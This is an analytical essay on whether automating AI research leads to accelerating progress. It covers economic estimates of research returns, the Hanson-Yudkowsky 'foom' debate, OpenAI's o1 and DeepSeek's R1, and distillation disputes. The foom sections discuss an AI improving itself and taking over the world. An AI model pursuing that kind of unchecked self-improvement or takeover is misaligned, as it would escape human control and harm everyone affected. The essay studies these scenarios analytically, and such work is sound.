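Laboratories seem to find some value in outside research. Epoch AI observes that the big ones still follow the academic literature, and that many researchers leave universities for companies with more computing power. Hiring these researchers brings in unpublished knowledge, including which experiments failed. It also means that a professor's new discoveries, which would have counted as outside research before the move, count as the company's own afterwards. If companies hired most of the best academics, the outside share of discoveries would fall even though the same people were having the same ideas.

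For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about what they expected from automated research. They included nine academics, seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left such companies. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path, through steady improvement, to AI that could do AI research. Academics were more divided, and more of them thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

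It isn't obvious which group had better evidence. Company researchers said they had seen sceptics' predictions fail first-hand. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. The sample was small and not random (182 people were invited), and the models participants had in mind are now badly out of date.

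Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. If they are right, a company might replace most of the people who run its experiments but still depend on people, some of them at universities or rival companies, for new research directions.

### When laboratories publish less

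Most of DeepSeek-V3's outside methods came from other companies, so a laboratory has more to lose if companies stop publishing than if universities do. In the earlier example, 3 of a laboratory's 10 units of yearly progress come from outside. If these split in the same proportion as DeepSeek's borrowed methods, companies supply 2.25 and universities 0.75. Should every rival go silent, the laboratory's progress would fall from 10 units to 7.75, and university researchers would have to produce four times as much to make up the difference. (The split comes from a count of methods and may be quite different by value.)

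Some companies have become more secretive. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba was keeping its best models closed and that Meta, once the main American advocate of open models, was moving in the same direction, though it planned to release open versions eventually. According to *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026), companies also routinely develop open-source tools further in private. As a result, no complete public recipe exists for large-scale reinforcement learning with mixture-of-experts models.

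Several Chinese companies went against this trend and became more open after DeepSeek released R1, and Lambert argues that openness saves them money. Around 80% of the computation behind a leading model goes into research rather than the final training run, so when one company publishes a detailed report, the others can skip some expensive experiments. Closed laboratories read the same reports, but Lambert thinks they benefit less because they are already some months ahead.

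Ideas also spread despite secrecy, because researchers change jobs and outsiders can work from hints. A small academic team built a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before the full method was public. It scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Three participants in the interviews doubted that laboratories could keep an advantage secret for long, given staff moves, espionage and independent discovery.

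The flow of published research could also grow, because researchers outside the laboratories now use the laboratories' models. If a model doubled what academics produce, every company that reads their papers would benefit, including the model maker's competitors. This gives the maker a reason to keep the model to itself. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. For models that can do AI research, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

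The most common reason participants gave for expecting secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants said that companies would rather spend scarce computing power on their own research. One guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of researchers who earn $1 million. Participants in ten interviews also argued the opposite, that companies need revenue and can't afford to hold back a model while rivals sell theirs. A company could sell a weaker version and keep the stronger one for itself, which would speed up outside researchers, but less than its own.

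Outside researchers who worked faster would still need chips to test their ideas. AI could help a university group write ten times as many experiments, but if its computers were already busy, most of the experiments would have to wait. The group might do better to look for methods that take little compute to check, or to publish untested proposals and leave the large experiments to companies. The companies would then still use outside ideas, but would pay for most of the testing.

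## Epoch AI's estimate of returns to research, for one laboratory and for the field

When AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress keeps accelerating only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find. Economists study this balance with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for whole economies. In the Epoch AI post that criticised paper counts, Ho and Whitfill applied the model to AI, measuring research effort first by the number of papers published in a field and then by the staff and computing power of one company, OpenAI.

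### The Jones model

Leaving out a constant, the model is

$$\dot{A} = F(L,K)^{\lambda}\,A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. If developers need a third of last year's training compute to reach the same performance, $A$ has tripled. $\dot{A}$ is how much $A$ rises per year. $L$ is research labour, $K$ is the computing power available for experiments, and $F$ combines the two into a single quantity of research effort.

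The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much a larger effort helps at any one time. Doubling the effort doubles progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because people working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the percentage improvement that a given effort produces.

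Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the yearly growth rate of efficiency, $g_A = F^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. This rate stays constant only if $F^{\lambda}$ grows exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Writing $g_F$ for the growth rate of research effort, this means that $\lambda g_F = \beta g_A$, and therefore

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_F}$$

The returns to research, $r$, are the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If both have grown steadily, we can estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$.

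Suppose that AI supplies all the research labour and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling efficiency then allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same chips. If research effort rises in proportion, $F$ is proportional to $A$, and the growth rate $g_A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. The growth rate rises with every improvement if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is above 1, and falls if $r$ is below 1.

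A toy example from Forethought shows both cases. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and $r$ is about 0.63. If the second and third doublings instead require 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and $r$ is about 1.7. Taken literally, the model then fits infinitely many doublings into eight months, although physical limits would stop the process.

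Progress can still be fast when $r$ is below 1. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling took a month and $r$ were 0.7, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in a year before slowing considerably.

The argument assumes that AI replaces all the labour counted in the estimate of $r$. If the estimate counts researchers across the field, the model describes what happens once AI has replaced all of them.

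### Papers across a field

For their field-wide measure, Ho and Whitfill used OpenAlex, a database of publications, to count papers on language processing and deep learning. They made similar counts for computer vision and reinforcement learning. A count of papers gives more weight to productive researchers than a count of people would. They then compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of how quickly efficiency had improved in each area.

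All three central estimates of $r$ were above 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). An earlier estimate for computer chess, where engine ratings provide a much better record of progress, was 0.83. Forethought, which also used researcher numbers across whole fields, guessed that $r$ for AI software was between 1 and 4.

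The figure for language models leaves out useful work in other areas, such as the image research that produced residual connections, and includes many papers that never influenced a frontier model. It also relies on a single average growth rate for efficiency rather than yearly data. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of $\lambda$ were above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is more reliable than either exponent.

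### Staff and computing power at OpenAI

Papers are a poor measure of work inside companies, where many people train models and publish nothing. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They give growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 means a quantity triples in a year.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Multiplies each year by |
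|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Training efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0 |

To combine staff and computing into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company which divides its budget well will spend more on whichever input contributes more. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, which puts computing at 59%. A more careful calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, puts it at about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 67%:

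$$g_F = 0.67\times1.3 + 0.33\times0.85 \approx 1.15 \qquad r = \frac{1.1}{1.15} \approx 0.96$$

This is just below the threshold, but too close to be conclusive. The choice of weights makes little difference, since $r$ would be 0.99 with a 59% weight on computing and 0.93 with a 75% weight. The rate of efficiency growth matters much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending partly on model size and on whether the estimates cover only pretraining or all of a model's development. The value of $r$ would be about 0.35 at 1.5 times a year and 2.0 at 10 times.

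Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It divides growth in efficiency by growth in staff at frontier laboratories, without counting their computing power. It mainly uses the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips, whereas Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.1 is for training efficiency. Tadepalli calculates that knowing just the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress would accelerate on fixed chips, more than all the other inputs combined.

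The estimate of 0.96 combines one laboratory's inputs with progress across the field. Its denominator is based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, but its numerator is the efficiency growth of language models in general, to which many people outside OpenAI contributed. Suppose a small company adopts every published method while its own research effort grows at a rate of only 0.1 a year. If its models also become three times as efficient each year, the same calculation gives an $r$ of 11. The result is this high because the calculation omits most of the effort behind the company's progress, not because its researchers are extraordinarily productive.

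Ho and Whitfill recognise this problem and expect that including universities would raise the estimate, because academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. They don't calculate a corrected value, since nobody has good data on how much computing power academics used over the years. As an illustration, suppose that academic work made up 30% of the total and grew at a rate of about 0.3, with OpenAI's effort as the rest. Total effort would then have grown at about 0.9, and

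$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.9} \approx 1.22$$

The estimate for OpenAI now appears to fall on the other side of the threshold, only because we counted more of the people who contributed to the same progress. The adjustment should be smaller if outside ideas rarely work in frontier models. It could even reverse direction if we also counted rival laboratories, because a young company can grow faster than OpenAI did.

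### When computing power stays fixed

These values of $r$ come from years in which computing power grew along with staff. If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, only part of the research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill represent this with a standard formula in which labour and computing can partly replace each other:

$$F = K^{0.67}L^{0.33}$$

With $K$ fixed and $L$ proportional to $A$, research effort grows only as $A^{0.33}$. Progress therefore accelerates only if $0.33\,r$ is greater than 1. This divides every estimate by about three:

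| Measure of research effort | $r$ | Corrected for fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| The same with slower-growing academic work (illustrative) | 1.22 | 0.41 |

After the correction, 0.32 and 0.41 are both far below 1, so the answer no longer depends on whether we count one laboratory or the whole field. Even if efficiency grew tenfold a year, OpenAI's figure would be only about 0.67, and getting it above 1 would take more than thirtyfold growth a year. The top of the range for language papers, 3.21, would still be slightly above 1 after division by three.

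Forethought makes a smaller correction, lowering its range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. One reason its correction is smaller is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the formula, the useful amount of $K$ would then grow with $A$ even with the same number of chips, and the reason for dividing by three would mostly disappear. But this helps less if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the newest ones, which keep getting larger.

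### Why a field-wide estimate does not fit one laboratory

Suppose that a laboratory supplies 20% of the effective research effort behind AI progress. AI systems then multiply the laboratory's effort by ten, while everyone else works as before. If the efforts simply add up, the total is

$$0.2\times10 + 0.8 = 2.8$$

times what it was. With $\lambda$ equal to 1, progress becomes 2.8 times as fast. Someone who put the laboratory's tenfold increase directly into a model of the field would overestimate the new pace by a factor of more than three.

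The condition for accelerating progress changes too. Write $s$ for the laboratory's share of the total effort. If only the laboratory's effort grows with efficiency, a 1% gain in efficiency increases the total effort by only $s$%. Progress then accelerates only if

$$s\,r > 1$$

If the laboratory supplies 20% of all research effort, $r$ would have to be above 5. After the tenfold increase, its share is 71%, and $r$ only has to be above 1.4. If $r$ is 1.22, the illustrative field-wide value, the laboratory would need to supply 82% of all effort, which means multiplying its original effort by about 18. These figures leave out the correction for fixed computing power, which would make the condition harder to meet. A field-wide $r$ applies to a single laboratory only once that laboratory does nearly all of the field's effective research.

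The calculation assumes that all results reach everybody. If the laboratory used nobody else's results, its progress would depend only on its own effort and would become ten times as fast, though it would start out slower. Real laboratories are somewhere in between because they read one another's papers but keep many results secret.

It also matters how inside and outside work combine:

| Assumption | Total effort after the laboratory's tenfold increase |
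|---|---|
| The efforts add | 2.8 times |
| Half of the laboratory's additional work repeats what others are doing | 1.9 times |
| The contributions multiply, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| The scarcer contribution sets the pace | No change |

In the last two rows, inside and outside work are complements, as in the earlier example of a laboratory that dismisses its staff. An estimate of $r$ already allows for the usual amount of duplicated work, because $r$ includes $\lambda$. The estimate would be too high if AI researchers duplicated one another's work more than people do.

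That is quite likely at first, because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A tenfold increase inside a single laboratory may therefore be worth less than the same increase spread over many organisations with different models. But copies in one laboratory can share code and experiment logs immediately, which rival companies won't do.

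Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, also objects to the model itself, which assumes that with enough researchers, progress can be as fast as we like. But no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to try some changes before they can plan the next ones. Training runs are similar, since each step starts from the result of the previous one.

In Trammell's version, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. Progress on fixed inputs still won't keep accelerating if $r$ is below 1. If $r$ is above 1, progress will now keep accelerating only if this technology also improves fast enough.

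### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, had earlier looked at limited computing power in individual firms. Each firm in their model has its own efficiency, computing power and labour, and the equation has no term for anything the firm learns from others. They wanted to know how easily labour can replace computing power in research, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In the notation used here, with $\varepsilon$ for the weight of computing power, their conditions for explosive progress on fixed chips are:

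| Labour and computing power | Value of $\sigma$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each other easily | Above 1 | $r > 1$ |
| Partly replace each other | 1 | $(1-\varepsilon)\,r > 1$ |
| Need each other | Below 1 | $\beta < 0$ |

Ho and Whitfill's division by three applies when $\sigma$ is exactly 1. If labour and computing power are complements, acceleration requires a negative $\beta$, which means that each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier. With a negative $\beta$, even a constant number of human researchers would produce explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

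The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If firms responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and employees can replace each other. The data gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

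Whitfill and Wu then changed the measure from raw computing power to the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive, because the models grew faster than computing became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that more labour is useless without more experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need to test ideas near the frontier.

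The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing, one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and assumed it applied to every firm in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The staff figures also include people who do no research.

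Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from how a firm divides its spending between people and chips, so they didn't need to know which of the firm's ideas came from outside. Their conditions for explosive progress do depend on where ideas come from, because those conditions include $\lambda$ and $\beta$. A firm that had relied on other people's discoveries might slow down if these stopped coming, even if it had very good substitutes for computing power.

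### Feedback between groups of researchers

A model with several groups of researchers can include this dependence directly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software can help chip designers, and better chips allow more software experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

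In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't change this result if further tasks are automated fast enough. Because the simulation models whole sectors of the economy, it automates software research at every laboratory, so we can learn little from it about a company that has automated only its own.

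The same mathematics can describe one laboratory and the researchers around it. Cunningham and colleagues explain the condition with a table of numbers, or matrix, in which each entry gives the effect of a 1% gain in one technology on the yearly improvement of another. With some invented numbers:

| | 1% more efficiency at the laboratory | 1% more efficiency outside |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement at the laboratory | +0.8% | +0.4% |
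| Yearly improvement outside | +0.4% | +0.5% |

Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1. Here it is

$$\rho = \frac{0.8+0.5}{2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{0.8-0.5}{2}\right)^2 + 0.4\times0.4} \approx 1.08$$

The laboratory, at 0.8, and the outsiders, at 0.5, can keep accelerating together, but neither could alone. If the laboratory stops sharing its results and tools, the bottom left entry becomes zero and $\rho$ falls to 0.8. The laboratory can still read everything the outsiders publish, but its discoveries no longer speed up their work. Secrecy might give the laboratory a lead and still end the acceleration. If the laboratory's own loop were stronger, say 1.2, it could accelerate without the outsiders.

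### The gain from each improvement in AI

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough. They measured AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is, in simplified notation,

$$r \times u \times e > 1$$

where $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and $e$ is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by one natural-logarithm unit, or about 2.7 times. They set $r$ to 1, because efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, and estimated $e$ at 6.5. It follows that $u$ has to be at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

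To estimate the actual value, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave no clear benefit to engineers at the start of this period. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, staff reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, this is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not strong enough yet, but is getting stronger.

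The true figure for the period may be even lower. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it measures the output of staff, not of research as a whole. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, four times the labour gives only 1.6 times the effort, or about 3% per point.

But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose the first 12 points doubled staff output and the last 4 doubled it again. The recent gain would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples, $r$ is 2.1 and the required gain falls from the calculated 9% to about 7%. Research effort may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal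 coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

All these estimates of $r$ assume that past growth was steady. That assumption is less safe for recent data, because METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled.

The calibration combines efficiency growth for language models in general, staff growth at several frontier laboratories, and the fourfold gain at Anthropic alone. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless express the result as a condition for one firm. Anthropic would meet it if its research were 15% more productive with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7, which scores one point less. This is correct only if all of Anthropic's progress comes from its own research, or if people outside the company gain just as much from the new model.

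In the earlier example, the laboratory made 70% of its progress itself. If outsiders got no benefit from its new model, its own research effort would have to rise by about 22% per point to have the same effect as a 15% rise everywhere. The required rise would shrink as the laboratory's share of the total grew.

A single firm can also expand its computing power more easily than the field can. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic part of their model can represent one AI company's revenue as well as a whole economy's output. A company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips without raising their price very much. Because its computing power isn't fixed, dividing $r$ by three is too pessimistic for it, and it could keep accelerating for a while even if the field could not.

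## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: whether the leader pulls ahead

A laboratory that speeds up its own research will pull ahead only if its rivals can't copy it fast enough. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They used "foom" to mean a sudden jump in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky expected such a jump to be local and to take weeks or hours rather than years.

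Both men thought machine intelligence could make the world economy grow far faster, but they disagreed about whether one project could outgrow everyone else or whether shared and traded knowledge would let the others keep up.

### Hanson's case for sharing

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had any chance, then described the closest real attempt he knew of. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for people who build tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these inventions didn't make the team radically more productive, even at inventing tools. Engelbart lost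 most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a company that works in secret has to find them all itself.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leader gets ahead of its competitors. The gap is smaller if information leaks, competitors use common standards, or they need one another's products. It is larger if a design depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. In a later restatement, *Foom Debate, Again*, he counts three past events that suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate of the world's capabilities: the arrival of humans, farming and industry.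 Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and all three seem to have come mainly from better ways to share innovations. He considers this weak evidence about AI, but better than theories untested on real cases.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local jump

Yudkowsky replied that no earlier invention had changed the inventor very much. Science and writing make people more effective, but their brains stay as they were. An AI that redesigns itself would improve the very thing that makes the improvements. He compared this to a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance $x$ grows in a straight line. If its speed depends on how far it has already gone, then

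$$\frac{dx}{dt} = cx \qquad\text{and so}\qquad x = x_0e^{ct}$$

and the growth is exponential. Since human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially with unchanged brains, Yudkowsky expected growth to be faster than exponential once the researcher improved as well. He thought this was why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

This explains only why the jump might be fast. To argue that it would also be local, Yudkowsky pointed to the AI programs of 2008, which could share almost nothing with one another. Each had its own architecture, so if two of them learned to recognise an apple, they stored the concept in different forms and neither could use the other's. An improvement to one program's code would be even harder to transfer to another. The gains would therefore stay with the program that made them.

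He also described an imaginary race between research teams of emulated people who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary humans. At that speed, a lead of fifty minutes equals about a year of work. If the leading team used that time to make itself think even faster, its lead would grow. Yudkowsky conceded that this needn't happen if most of the research that benefits any team comes from outside it, because a local advantage of 50% would then not compound much.

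The answer therefore depends on what he called the landscape of the technology. He described three possibilities:

- Smooth: nobody dominates, even if competitors share nothing.
- Steep: a project that keeps its results to itself can pull ahead through compound growth, but if everyone shares, no project controls enough of the progress to dominate.
- Cliffs: one discovery can put a project out of reach even if everyone shared until the day before. A project might also leave the exchange, continue to read everyone's open research and keep its own results private.

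Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably in the steep category and AI in the category with cliffs. Hanson objected that people can turn almost any technology into a winner-take-all contest by expecting one, because each side then stops sharing. To show that AI was different, Yudkowsky would need an argument that didn't depend on this effect.

Hanson also disputed the claim about trade. He wrote that new technologies usually appear in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat an established group whose members can use each other's improvements. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by about twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to taking over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI wouldn't do all of this in a week. It might need some years to reach the critical point, and even a jump that took two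 years would be enough for his argument.

### How the arguments have aged

Hanson's view on standards was closer to what happened. Laboratories now mostly build Transformers, often with the same software, so a method that works in one model often works in another. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He expected AIs to use Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models instead learned from ordinary writing, with little contribution from Cyc.

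Yudkowsky's prediction of a small project that nobody notices also looks poor. The leading models come from some of the most closely watched companies in the world, which spend many billions of dollars on chips. Nor did he foresee that AIs would have a common language. Two models with quite different internals can both read and write English, so one can learn from text the other has written.

That didn't settle their argument about whether the leader pulls ahead. Yudkowsky later asked a related question: if knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, why isn't the most advanced country's economy pulling further and further ahead of the next one? He answered that knowledge doesn't stay within a country's borders. Whether it stays within a laboratory depends on how quickly others can copy a discovery that its owner tries to keep secret, and OpenAI's o1 is a well-documented case.

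### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Before answering, the model works through the problem in a long written chain of thought, where it can correct its mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's score on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad would place it among the top 500 students in the country.

OpenAI disclosed that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to think productively, and that the process needed little data. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, the rule for rewarding answers or the size of the model.

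Users could not see the chain of thought either, only a summary of it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found this frustrating because users pay for the hidden tokens. He quotes OpenAI's reasons, which included user experience and competitive advantage. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the model's unedited reasoning, and did not want to show users reasoning it had not trained to be acceptable. Rivals could have trained on the full text, so hiding it removed the easiest way to copy the model.

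But other laboratories still learned from the o1 announcement that the approach worked, what the general method was, and that more computing power would improve the results. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others are willing to put much more effort into it.

### What DeepSeek reconstructed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 and releases a preview |
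| November 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba release previews of their own reasoning models |
| December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 and announces o3; Google releases an experimental reasoning model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its parameters and a paper on the method |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering |

R1-Zero, one of two models described in DeepSeek's paper, started from the company's general model V3 and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, using GRPO. DeepSeek gave it problems with checkable answers, rewarded it for correct answers and for using the required format, and showed it no worked solutions. During training, its answers became longer, and it began to check and revise its work. Its accuracy on AIME, the olympiad qualifier, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

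R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning, and trained it further afterwards. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for the full o1, but 71.5% against o1's 75.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

DeepSeek also reported what had not worked. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on a search through possible lines of reasoning, or on a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek had tried both and found them difficult to scale. This was useful to other laboratories, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trained o1. DeepSeek reproduced most of o1's results, perhaps by a different method.

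R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, but that gap is a poor measure of how far behind DeepSeek was. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delay longer. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1's announcement, so it wasn't starting from nothing. OpenAI had also already announced o3 by the time R1 came out.

Release dates can also overstate how far behind a lab is. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, but Anthropic didn't release its first one until five months after the announcement. If the rumour is true, most of that delay came after Anthropic had worked out the method.

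DeepSeek seems to have needed much less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and guesses that o1 took about $4\times10^{25}$, ten times as many. The figure for o1 is speculative and is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little computing power. Neither figure includes the experiments that came before the final training, and Epoch AI thinks many claims about how little R1 cost are exaggerated.

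R1 mattered to companies other than OpenAI and DeepSeek because OpenAI had kept o1's method secret, while DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results and that anyone could use. A leader can decide what it publishes, but it can't stop a follower from rediscovering its findings and publishing them. The best-informed rival may therefore determine how long a secret lasts for the whole field.

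### The dispute over distillation

OpenAI soon claimed that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train R1 on those outputs, but that V3 had learned from web pages, which may contain text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't inspect everything that went into V3. R1-Zero's training shows that a model can learn to reason without copying worked solutions, but R1-Zero itself started from V3.

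Anthropic later made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At around 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens, in 800,000 examples, to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. Lambert, cited earlier on open models, thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

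Some analysts look for copying by comparing the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often. By this method, DeepSeek appears to have switched from training on text written by OpenAI's models to text written by Google's. But Epoch AI has also seen suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's, and isn't sure how much weight such evidence deserves. Models can pick up one another's wording from the web without anyone intending it.

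### Three ways to catch up

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether companies with little computing power could make up for the shortage by using what they had more efficiently. In 2025, Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. A better method narrows such a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

A follower can catch up by inventing better methods than the leader's. It has good reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of computation, because a failed training run costs it less than it would cost a company whose runs are many times larger. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO. But followers can afford fewer experiments, and some inventions are worth more to whoever trains the biggest models. Leaders can also hire more of the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around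 $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore thinks followers will probably innovate more slowly than leaders.

Followers can also replicate what leaders have discovered, as with o1, and avoid many failed experiments. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, and the leader would keep making progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the research. Leaders also read followers' papers, and have more computing power to apply what they learn.

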